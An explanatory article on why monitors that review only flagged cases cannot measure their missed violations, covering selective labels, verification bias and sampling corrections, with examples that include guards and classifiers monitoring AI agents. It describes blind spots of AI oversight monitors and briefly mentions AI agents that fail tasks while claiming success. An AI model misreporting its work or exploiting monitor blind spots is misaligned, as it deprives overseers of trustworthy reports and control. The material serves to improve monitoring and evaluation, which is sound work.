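# Why a monitor cannot measure its own missed cases, and how they can be estimated

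## What a monitor's records show and what they leave out

A monitor is a person or system that examines cases and flags suspected violations. A violation is whatever the monitor is meant to catch, such as a tumour, a false tax return or a harmful action. Monitors include radiologists who read screening mammograms, tax agency programs that choose which returns to audit, and classifiers that watch what an AI agent does with a company's email. A monitor that also blocks whatever it flags is a guard.

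Checking a case properly takes time and money, so many organisations check only the flagged ones. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) gives insurance fraud and tax audits as examples. An insurer may investigate only the claims that a predictive model picks out, and the US Internal Revenue Service uses a model of filing errors to select returns for audit. Both get data only on cases that already looked suspicious. However long an organisation does this, it learns a good deal about its alarms but very little about the violations that raised no alarm.

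### The four outcomes

Every case that passes a monitor ends in one of four ways.

| | Violation | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Caught violation (true positive), *C* | False alarm (false positive), *F* |
| **Not flagged** | Miss (false negative), *M* | Correct pass (true negative), *P* |

With the letters standing for the number of cases in each cell, the basic rates are:

- Precision, *C* / (*C* + *F*): the share of flagged cases that are violations. Medicine calls it the positive predictive value.
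- Recall, *C* / (*C* + *M*): the share of all violations that the monitor flagged. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- Miss rate, *M* / (*C* + *M*): the share of all violations that the monitor let pass, which is one minus recall.
- False-alarm rate, *F* / (*F* + *P*): the share of harmless cases that the monitor flagged.
- Prevalence, (*C* + *M*) / (*C* + *F* + *M* + *P*): the share of all cases that are violations.

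The names vary a little between fields. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025), a paper on finding bugs in JavaScript engines, uses "precision", "recall" and "false alarm rate" as above, while *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses "false-positive rate" for the last. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The two can differ by a factor of hundreds.

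Reviewing the flagged cases fills in the top row of the table. For the bottom row, the organisation knows only the total, *M* + *P*, and cannot tell how much of it is *M* and how much is *P*. Precision can be calculated from the top row alone, but the other four rates all require a number from the bottom row.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 actions and flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers check all 2,000 and confirm 800 as violations. Assume for now that their verdicts are always right. The other 1,200 flags were then false alarms, so precision is 40%. Nobody reviews the 998,000 actions that the monitor didn't flag.

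The monitor's records would be the same whether it had missed 200 violations or 7,200.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed violations | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Misses | 200 | 7,200 |
| All violations | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |
| Correct passes | 997,800 | 990,800 |
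| False-alarm rate | 0.120% | 0.121% |

The monitor's logs and the reviewers' verdicts are identical in worlds A and B. World A has a fairly good monitor and few violations. In world B, violations are eight times as common and the monitor misses nine out of ten.

The confirmed violations, as a share of all cases, equal prevalence multiplied by recall. That is 0.001 × 0.8 in world A and 0.008 × 0.1 in world B, and both come to 0.0008, or 800 in a million. The records give only this product, so they don't determine prevalence or recall separately. If a system moved from world A to world B between one month and the next, there would be eight times as many violations and the monitor's recall would fall from 80% to 10%, but the monthly report would not change.

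Calculating recall only on cases where the truth is known can overstate it. In the example, this gives 800 out of 800, or 100%, because the monitor flagged every known violation. Cook proved a general result of this kind. If a classifier raises an alarm above some score but is tested only on cases that scored above a lower cut-off, its measured sensitivity is higher than its true sensitivity, and its measured specificity (the share of harmless cases it lets pass) is lower than its true specificity. When the cut-off is raised to the alarm threshold itself, as in the example, measured sensitivity is 100% and measured specificity is zero in both worlds.

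### How far recall can range

Worlds A and B are only two of many possibilities, because the number of misses, *M*, could be anything from 0 to 998,000. Recall is 800 / (800 + *M*). It is 100% if there were no misses, and 800 / 998,800, or about 0.08%, if every unflagged action was a violation. Both extremes are implausible, but they are consistent with the records.

Collecting more of the same data does not narrow the range of possible recall. With a hundred times as much traffic, the monitor might flag 200,000 actions and the reviewers confirm 80,000. The organisation could then be very sure that precision is close to 40%, but recall could still be anywhere between 0.08% and 100%. Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine its value. Precision is identified here but recall is not, so the uncertainty about recall is not due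 to a small sample.

Economists handle such cases with a method called partial identification, which Stoye (2020) describes as the analysis of bounds that follow from imperfect data and weak but credible assumptions. He applied it to the spread of COVID-19, where only a small and unrepresentative part of the population had taken a test. Manski and Molinari (2020) worked through the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, using figures from Illinois, New York and Italy. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people had been tested in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without assumptions about the untested, the range of possible infection rates is at least as wide as the untested share of the population, so it spans more than 98 percentage points in all three places. The test results, they wrote, "reveal almost nothing about the population infection rate". The same arithmetic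 applies to the monitor. In the running example, prevalence could be anything from 0.08% to 99.88%, a range of 99.8 points, which equals the unflagged share.

Assumptions narrow the range, but credible ones may not narrow it enough to be useful. Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones, which was reasonable when a person generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. With this assumption and a rough range for test accuracy, they put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. The upper limits fell a lot but were still of little use for planning hospital beds.

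The equivalent assumption for a monitor is that violations are no more common among unflagged actions than among flagged ones. This ought to hold for any monitor that does better than chance. In the example, it limits violations among the 998,000 unflagged actions to 40%, or 399,200, which raises the lowest possible recall from 0.08% to 0.2%. A stronger assumption, if there are good grounds for it, is that at most 1% of all actions are violations. Then there are at most 10,000 violations, and recall is at least 8%. Both worlds are still possible under that limit, and the improvement comes entirely from a belief about prevalence that the monitor's records cannot support.

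### Why the false-alarm rate is easier to know

The false-alarm rate also depends on the unflagged cases, since its denominator is the number of harmless cases. But it barely differs between the two worlds, at 0.120% in world A and 0.121% in world B, because the 7,000 extra misses in world B reduce the number of harmless cases by only 0.7%, from 999,000 to 992,000. The same misses multiply the number of violations by eight.

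If at most 1% of actions are violations, the false-alarm rate must lie between 0.1201% and 0.1212%, but recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. The narrow range for the false-alarm rate depends on violations being rare. In the absurd case where every unflagged action was a violation, the only harmless actions would be the 1,200 that the monitor flagged, and the false-alarm rate would be 100%. For most monitors it is safe to assume that violations are rare, so an organisation that reviews only its alarms can give a trustworthy figure for its false-alarm rate, but not for its recall.

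The rarity of violations also explains why 60% of alarms are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.12%. The 1,200 false alarms are a tiny share of the harmless actions but most of the flags. Precision is therefore a poor description of the monitor itself, because it depends on how common violations are. On a test set in which half the cases were violations, precision would be 99.8% for the monitor in world A and 98.8% even for the one in world B. *SITO* warns about this effect and therefore reports what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful, alongside the higher figure from its balanced test sets.

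### The usual dashboard figures

People who run monitors usually see a dashboard rather than a table with four cells, and most of the dashboard's figures can be calculated from the flagged cases.

The simplest of these records is the number of alarms, or the block rate if the monitor is a guard. In the example, the rate is 0.2% in both worlds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways of detecting tasks that an AI agent had failed while claiming success, on a benchmark where the true outcomes were known. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, and so raised the same number of alarms, one caught 72% of the false successes and the other 13%. A change in the count is also hard to interpret, because alarms may rise when violations rise, when the monitor improves, or when it starts to flag more harmless cases.

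A count of zero alarms is no easier to interpret. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which looks for plausible-seeming failures in a working AI agent system, raised no alarms in twelve days of live use. Its precision was zero divided by zero, so the paper rightly does not report a value. The paper also counted no misses, because no human had found a failure first. The count would be the same whether there were no failures in those twelve days or there were failures that nobody noticed.

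Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that security teams judged by tickets processed have a reason to close alerts quickly as false positives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*. If they do, even the top row of the table is unreliable.

Most validations report precision, which can be high even when a monitor misses many cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model's labelling of job postings as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the postings flagged as remote would find the label almost always right and would probably check no further. But the model had missed many remote postings, and 69% of the misses were in the four groups of postings where remote work was most likely. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bugs, reports 100% precision and an estimated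 45 missed bugs. Reviewers discovered that bugs had been missed only because they sampled the excluded records.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that Uber places around its customer-facing AI agents. The guard reads each request and reply and blocks those that fall outside the agent's job. On a benchmark of labelled messages, a generic version had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 75.0%. A version with a carefully revised list of permitted requests had a precision only one point higher, at 96.3%, but its recall was 95.3%, so the miss rate fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised recall again, to 98.0%, but lowered precision to 92.2%. Someone who saw only the precision figures would have thought the first change trivial and the second harmful.

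US regulations require a dashboard of this sort for breast screening (eCFR). Every mammography facility must calculate at least three figures each year: the positive predictive value, the cancer detection rate and the "recall rate", which here means the share of screening mammograms after which the woman is called back for more images, not the share of cancers caught. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found in women whose mammograms raised suspicion, per 1,000 patients. It therefore corresponds to prevalence multiplied by recall in the usual sense (sensitivity), and is the same in world A and world B. Facilities do not have to calculate sensitivity itself. When a facility learns of a missed cancer, staff must review the earlier images, but they are not required to search for such cases. One commenter on the rule proposed linking the audits to cancer registries. The US Food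 and Drug Administration replied that this was outside the rule's scope, though facilities were free to do it and to calculate more than the minimum (FDA 2023).

Engineers often compare two versions of a monitor by running the new one in "shadow mode", where it judges live traffic without acting on it, and counting how often it agrees with the current version. Agreement is almost certain to be high, because each version flags so few actions. If two versions each flag 2,000 of the million actions and have no flags in common, they still agree on 996,000 actions, or 99.6%. If they flag exactly the same actions, they agree completely, but they also miss the same violations, whether there are 200 of those or 7,200. Reviewing the flags of both versions gives the ratio of their recalls, because both recalls are fractions of the same unknown total. A version that catches twice as many violations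 as the other has twice the recall, but the two recalls could be 80% and 40% or 2% and 1%.

Pal and colleagues write that the allow rates, block rates and disagreements between the shadow and active versions in their telemetry point to examples worth investigating, but "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". Estimating those rates requires cases with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently. In their procedure, a stronger model judges production messages without seeing the guard's decision. Independent adjudication then covers the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since a violation that both models passed would otherwise go undetected. They report that the guard wrongly allows less than 2% in production, a figure that has to rest on such labels rather than on the block rate.

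Estimating the missed cases therefore requires information that the monitor's alarms do not supply and that would distinguish world A from world B.

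## When missed cases stay hidden and when they surface

The conclusion that a monitor's records cannot determine its recall rests on four premises:

1. The organisation's labels, meaning its verdicts on whether a case was a violation, come only from review.
2. Reviewers look only at flagged cases.
3. No other channel, such as a complaint or a later event, reveals the misses.
4. Nothing that reviewers learn about flagged cases carries over to unflagged ones.

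If all four premises hold, unflagged cases never get labels, and nothing else limits how many of them are violations. Anyone who claims to know a monitor's recall must therefore reject at least one premise. Even then, a few labels or a doubtful assumption may only narrow the range of possible recall values.

### Labels and reviews

Many datasets contain labels for cases that nobody reviewed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some definitions of sepsis require a blood culture, so patients who never had one count as free of the disease. If doctors test one group of patients less than another, the less-tested group will look healthier than it is. In the running example, an organisation that treated unreviewed actions the same way as untested patients would record all 998,000 unflagged actions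 as harmless and report a recall of 100%.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose a more careful version. They studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County that receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers choose which calls to investigate, and the county's data show only for those calls whether a child went into care within the next 730 days. The researchers modeled the workers' choices and recorded a call as a true negative if the model gave it less than a 5% chance of investigation, reasoning that experts who agree so consistently are probably right. That may be reasonable for experienced call workers, although they could share a mistaken belief, a possibility the researchers leave to later work. The approach doesn't help with an automated monitor, because a program with a fixed threshold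 treats similar cases consistently whether it is right or wrong.

The premise that reviewers look only at flagged cases is easier to change, since an organisation can also review some unflagged cases. What it learns depends on how it chooses them. If staff happened to come across 50 misses in the running example, recall could be at most 800 out of 850, or 94%, but it could be far lower. The organisation can estimate recall from a random sample of unflagged cases, because the sample represents the rest.

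### Who gets a label

Misses can also surface without review, because some violations have visible consequences. Whether anyone sees those consequences depends on what happens to a case after the monitor flags it or lets it pass.

| Setting | What a flag leads to | Cases that get a label | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits, insurance fraud | Investigation | Flagged | Misses |
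| Child-welfare calls | Investigation | Flagged | Misses |
| Bail | Jail until trial | Unflagged (released) | Needless detentions |
| Lending | Refusal | Unflagged (approved) | Wrong refusals |
| Card payments | Blocking | Unflagged (allowed), after a delay | Wrongly blocked payments, recent misses |

All five are forms of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named and defined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It arises when people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Their main example is bail. When a judge releases a defendant, the court later finds out whether the defendant returned for trial, but when a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned.

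In bail cases, the misses are visible, but recall still can't be determined because it also depends on how many violations the judges caught. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. If detention is the flag and failure to appear is the violation, the misses amount to 11.2% of all defendants. The other 26.4% were in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have failed to appear if released. The judges' recall could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 70%, and their precision anywhere from 0% to 100%.

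Kleinberg and colleagues call the problem "one-sided". They could work out what would happen if judges jailed some of the people they had released, because the data include what those people did. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, they had to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. This assumes that judges know nothing useful beyond what is in the data, but judges also see how defendants behave and dress. The results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information. The researchers also used differences in strictness between judges.

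Lenders face the same gap. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a small-loans company compare an algorithm with its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. There was no repayment data for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. The uncertainty in the comparison is proportional to the share of applications with no such data, so it is greatest for an algorithm that would approve many people whom the officers turned away. D'Amour also notes that a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant and leaves no trace, while a bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its accounts.

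Cardholder disputes reveal missed credit card fraud, but slowly. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains that a fraudulent payment gets its label when the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. That may take a week, or it may take two months, so his team waits about 60 days for disputes to arrive before using the data. Any count of misses for the past few weeks will be too low, which makes recall look better than it is.

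Complaints and other outside reports, including public reports of AI incidents, usually reveal only some of the misses. Suppose customers reported 300 violations that the monitor in the running example had missed. Recall could then be at most 800 out of 1,100, or 73%. This would rule out world A, which has only 200 misses, but not world B, which has 7,200. The count is closer to the true number of misses when victims can notice the harm. A cardholder can spot a fraudulent charge on a statement, but no individual victim is likely to notice an understated tax return.

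### Guards that block

A guard's false alarms may stay hidden as well as its misses, because a blocked action never has the consequences that would show whether it was harmful. A reviewer can still judge some blocked actions from their content, such as an email that contains a customer's password. A blocked payment is harder to judge, because an unusual purchase may come from a thief or from a customer on holiday. If nobody can judge the blocked cases reliably, the guard's precision cannot be determined from the data either.

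Manapat illustrates the problem with invented figures. A system scores 1,000,000 payments, blocks the 100,000 with the highest scores and allows the other 900,000, of which 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Anything from none to all of the blocked payments could have been fraudulent, so recall lies between 0% and 91%. Manapat proposes letting through a random 5% of the payments the system would have blocked. If 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent, precision is 80%, and about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were probably fraudulent. Recall is then about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The method costs money, since the company knowingly accepts some fraud. To reduce the cost, Manapat suggests letting through more payments that score just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. Each of these payments is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of being let through,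 so one with a 1% chance counts as 100 payments.

Hospitals can have the same problem with software that advises doctors not to order a test. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models on Stanford patient records to flag laboratory tests with predictable results. If a doctor follows the advice, the test is never done and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The remaining tests are those whose results were hard for the model to predict. In simulations, a standard measure of how well the models separated normal from abnormal results was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that worked. Withholding some alerts at random, and giving those cases extra weight, corrected the figure. The corrected estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell.

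An organisation cannot release blocked actions at random if a single violation could be disastrous. Doctors face a similar limit with comatose patients, because if they withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' judgements of what would have happened in the uncertain cases. An organisation can also ask experts what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead, but its estimate of precision then depends on how good those judgements are.

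### Estimating misses from calibrated scores

Many monitors give each case a probability of being a violation and flag the cases above a threshold. This suggests a way round the premise that nothing carries over from flagged to unflagged cases. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of violations, so that 20% of the cases with a score of 20% are violations. If the scores of the unflagged cases are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of misses:

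expected *M* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the score of one unflagged case. No one has to review any of them.

The calculation is correct, but it requires the monitor's scores to be calibrated among the unflagged cases, and reviewing flagged cases cannot establish that. Suppose the monitor in the running example gave the following scores.

| Group | Actions | Violations predicted | Violations in world A | Violations in world B |
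|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, score 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Flagged, score 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged, average score 0.02% | 998,000 | about 200 | 200 | 7,200 |

In both worlds, the reviewers would find the scores of the flagged actions perfectly calibrated. The scores of the unflagged actions add up to about 200, which gives an estimated recall of 80%. That estimate is correct in world A, but the true recall in world B is 10%. World B might contain 7,000 violations of a type that the monitor's designers never thought of, each with a score close to zero.

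Because the unflagged group is so large, even a tiny calibration error matters. The scores in world B are too low by only 0.7 percentage points on average. An error of that size among the 2,000 flagged actions would change the expected number of violations by 14. Chance would typically move the count by about 20, so the reviewers would probably not notice the error.

According to Corbin and colleagues, calibration among labelled cases carries over to unlabelled ones if the decision to label a case depends only on information that the model also has. Cases that look the same to the model then have the same risk whether or not they are labelled. But checking calibration at each level of risk requires some labelled cases at that level, and there are none below the monitor's threshold if only flagged cases are reviewed. If labelling depends on the outcome itself, a perfectly calibrated model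 can look miscalibrated. Suppose that every violation is labelled but only half of the harmless cases are. Among cases that the model correctly scores at 50% risk, two-thirds of the labelled ones will be violations, so the model will seem to underestimate the risk.

People often choose cases for review using information that the model lacks, which can make the estimate far too high. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients with chest pain, half have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and half have an abnormal one. Some heart disease does not show up on an ECG, but doctors may suspect it from a patient's symptoms or blood results and order a definitive test.

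| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Tested | 125, of whom 80 have it | 900, of whom 270 have it |
| Risk among tested patients | 64% | 30% |
| Untested | 875, of whom 20 have it | 100, of whom 30 have it |
| Risk among untested patients | 2.3% | 30% |

A model that uses only the ECG and is trained on tested patients will give patients with a normal ECG a score of 64% and those with an abnormal ECG 30%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated among tested patients. But adding them up for the untested patients gives an estimate of 590 missed cases, when there are only 50. The doctors found 350 of the 400 cases, a recall of 87.5%, but the estimate would put recall at 37%. The model also ranks the untested patients in the wrong order, because it gives those with a normal ECG the higher risk score.

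Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) describe this mechanism in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* and report signs of it in real patients. They trained three models on emergency patients whose doctors had examined their heart arteries through a catheter, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. Untested patients had no catheter results to compare with the predictions, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days. Here the AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

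A cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis, and changing the outcome could itself have lowered the AUC, but that probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Models trained on data from a different hospital to recognise heart attacks scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the same untested patients and outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the ECG normal, scored only 0.31. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues could not prevent the reversal by reweighting patients according to their ECGs. They had to use the true probability of testing, which depended on information the model did not have.

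Commercial tools also estimate performance from partly labelled data. NannyML's *Getting Probability Distribution of Performance Metric when some observations have labels* describes a method for cases such as credit scoring, in which rejected applicants never get a label. The software estimates a probability distribution for a metric such as accuracy, once from the labelled cases and once from the unlabelled cases, then multiplies the two distributions. This assumes that accuracy is the same in both groups. If the groups differ as much as the tested and untested patients in the example, more labelled data will narrow the combined estimate's range without bringing the estimate closer to the true value.

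### Similar problems

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that got through some process. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on aircraft damage during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald advised them to protect the places with few holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

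His inference required him to assume where enemy fire had struck all the aircraft, including the lost ones. Suppose 100 aircraft each take one hit and 80 return, five of them with engine hits. The same holes in the returning aircraft could arise in two different cases. If a quarter of all hits strike the engine, 25 aircraft were hit there and 20 of those were lost, so engine hits are very dangerous. If only 5% of hits strike the engine, all five aircraft hit there returned, and hits elsewhere caused all 20 losses.

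An air force knows how many aircraft failed to return, but not how they were damaged. An organisation with a monitor has the opposite problem, since it may have a complete log of unflagged actions but not know how many were violations. So no direct equivalent of Wald's assumption about where the hits fell would give the number of misses.

Sample selection bias is a broader term for errors that arise when the data come from a different mix of cases than the one of interest. If a survey reaches too few old people, for example, statisticians can give more weight to those who did answer. In one simulation, Corbin and colleagues made easy cases more likely to get labels. The model's measured sensitivity was 85%, although its true sensitivity was 75%. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of getting a label brought the estimate back to 75%. Weighting works only if every type of case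 has some chance of getting a label, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that selective labels often break this condition. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to give more weight to. Likewise, when only flagged cases go to review, there are no reviewed unflagged cases to give more weight to.

Noisy labels are labels that may be wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses studies that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending. This measure is noisy because the police do not catch everyone who reoffends and may arrest people who have not. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) distinguishes noisy labels from missing ones, using the example of a university that sees grades only for the students it admits. Better reviewers can correct wrong labels on flagged cases, but they cannot label cases they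 never see. Recall is still unknown in the running example, even though the example assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

Low prevalence lowers precision, as in the running example, and means reviewers must check more unflagged cases to find each miss. But recall is unknown at any prevalence if the unflagged cases have no labels. Suppose violations are common, and a monitor flags 2,000 of 4,000 cases, of which reviewers confirm 1,900. Precision is 95%, but recall could be anywhere from 49% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 2,000 cases are violations.

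## Verification bias in medical tests

A definitive test, such as a biopsy, settles whether a patient has a disease, but it may be painful, risky or expensive. Doctors therefore order it for most patients with a positive screening test and for few with a negative one. Because of those few, doctors usually know a little more about their missed cases than an organisation that reviews only its alarms. Verification bias is the error that arises when researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy only from patients who had the definitive test.

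The error is common in published research. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) covers three years of four radiology journals. Of the 776 articles that reported sensitivity or specificity, 211 had potential verification bias, and only 17.1% of those acknowledged it.

### How the bias arises

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients are scanned for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to every patient with an abnormal scan, and most of these patients agree. A few patients with normal scans also have a biopsy.

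| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancer found | 50 | 5 |
| No cancer found | 25 | 35 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had picked up 50 of them, which suggests a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with three-quarters of those with abnormal scans. Some of the other 360 patients with normal scans probably also had cancer, and the calculation leaves them out.

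Specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative, comes out too low for the same reason. Of the 60 patients whose biopsies found no cancer, 35 had normal scans, which gives a specificity of 58%. Most healthy patients have a normal scan and never have a biopsy, so false alarms make up far too large a share of the healthy patients in the calculation. Specificity can be distorted more than recall. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a test with a true recall of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, in a population where 10% have the disease. If doctors verify all the positive results and a tenth of the negative ones, recall appears to be 98% and specificity 47%.

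The size of the error in recall depends on how unevenly doctors verify the two groups. If *R* is the true recall, *v*₊ the share of caught violations that someone verifies and *v*₋ the share of misses that someone verifies, then

naive recall = *R* *v*₊ / (*R* *v*₊ + (1 − *R*) *v*₋)

Naive recall equals true recall when the two shares are equal. If nobody verifies any negatives, *v*₋ is zero and naive recall is 100%, whatever the true recall is.

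Suppose the organisation in the running example reviews all 2,000 flagged actions and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, which is 9,980 actions. In world A, which has 200 misses, it should expect to find about two of them. If it finds two, naive recall is 800 out of 802, or 99.8%, when the true figure is 80%. In world B, it should expect to find about 72 misses, and naive recall would be 92% when the true figure is 10%. The number of misses found in the unflagged sample would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, but an analyst who pooled all the reviewed cases would report recall above 90% in both.

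Precision can be unbiased because it concerns only flagged cases. In Alonzo's example, it is 47% among all 1,000 patients and 47% among the verified ones. Doctors can leave some positive results unverified, as long as the patients they verify have the disease as often as the others who tested positive. In the scan example, 50 of the 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so precision appears to be 67%. But 25 patients with abnormal scans had no biopsy. If these patients had the fewest symptoms and only five had cancer, true precision would be 55%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is unbiased when doctors refer patients for verification based on the test result alone, but not when they also use other information about the patient.

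### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It follows from Bayes' rule. Write *T*+ for a positive test, *T*− for a negative test and *D* for disease. Recall is the probability of a positive test among people with the disease:

recall = P(*T*+ and *D*) / P(*D*)

The top of the fraction is the probability of a positive test multiplied by the probability of disease given a positive test, P(*T*+) · P(*D*|*T*+). Everyone with the disease tests either positive or negative, so the bottom is the sum of two such products:

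recall = P(*T*+) · P(*D*|*T*+) / [P(*T*+) · P(*D*|*T*+) + P(*T*−) · P(*D*|*T*−)]

Researchers can estimate every term on the right. The shares of positive and negative results come from all the patients, since everyone had the screening test. Researchers estimate P(*D*|*T*+), the precision, from the verified positives and P(*D*|*T*−) from the verified negatives.

In the scan example, 100 patients had an abnormal scan and 400 had a normal one. Biopsies found cancer in two-thirds of those tested in the first group and an eighth of those tested in the second, which implies about 67 and 50 cancers in the full groups. Recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan is therefore mediocre at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, although the uncorrected figures suggest the opposite.

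For the running example, the calculation is

0.002 × 0.4 / (0.002 × 0.4 + 0.998 × 2/9,980) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0002) = 80%

The reviewers checked one in every 100 unflagged actions, so each miss they found represents 100 misses. They found two, which implies 200 misses in total and a recall of 800 out of 1,000.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who are verified are as likely to have the disease as those who are not. Statisticians call the missing verdicts "missing at random" when this is true. An organisation that randomly selects unflagged actions for review makes the assumption true by design. Doctors do not select patients randomly, so the assumption may not hold, and the correction can then replace one error with another.

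Alonzo applies the method to a study of 487 patients who came to an emergency department with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Some then had an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, which served as the definitive test.

| | Positive scan | Negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80 | 407 |
| Had an angiogram | 50 | 28 |
| Artery disease found | 43 | 15 |

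Naive recall is 43 out of 58, or 74%, and corrected recall is 24%. The drop is large because 15 of the 28 patients who had an angiogram after a negative scan had the disease, and the correction applies that 54% rate to the 379 patients with negative scans who had no angiogram. But doctors sent only 7% of the patients with negative scans for an angiogram, presumably those who worried them for other reasons. If the disease were a tenth as common among the patients they did not send, recall would be about 66%.

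Kosinski and Barnhart proposed a method, which Alonzo also describes, for showing how much the estimates depend on this assumption. They calculate recall and specificity for every possible number of diseased patients among the unverified. In the chest-pain study, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The corrected estimates, 24% recall and 94% specificity, are consistent with the data but not confirmed by them. The data rule out the naive estimates, 74% recall and 65% specificity, because any split of the unverified patients that gives a recall of 74% also gives a specificity above 91%.

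Researchers who know more about their patients can weaken the assumption. For example, they can apply the correction separately to each group of patients with the same age and symptoms, so that verification has to be unrelated to disease only within each group. When there are many characteristics to account for, they use statistical models that predict either who has the disease or who gets verified. Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two types of model and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. These methods still fail if doctors chose whom to verify based on something that the records leave out.

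### When the sample contains few misses

The correction can be very unstable even when its assumption holds. In the running example, the reviewers found two misses among 9,980 unflagged actions, but they could easily have found none, one or three by chance.

| Misses found | Estimated total misses | Naive recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 99.9% | 89% |
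| 2 | 200 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 300 | 99.6% | 73% |

In world A, such a sample has about a 13% chance of containing no misses, which would lead the organisation to conclude that its monitor catches everything. The sample can still distinguish a fairly good monitor from a very bad one, because three or fewer misses would be practically impossible in world B, where the expected number is 72. However, it cannot distinguish a recall of 73% from one of 89%. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty.

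Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in the scan example. If four instead of five of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, corrected recall would have been 63% instead of 57%. It would have been 77% with two cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. They argue that a robust method's results should not change this much when one patient in 500 changes status.

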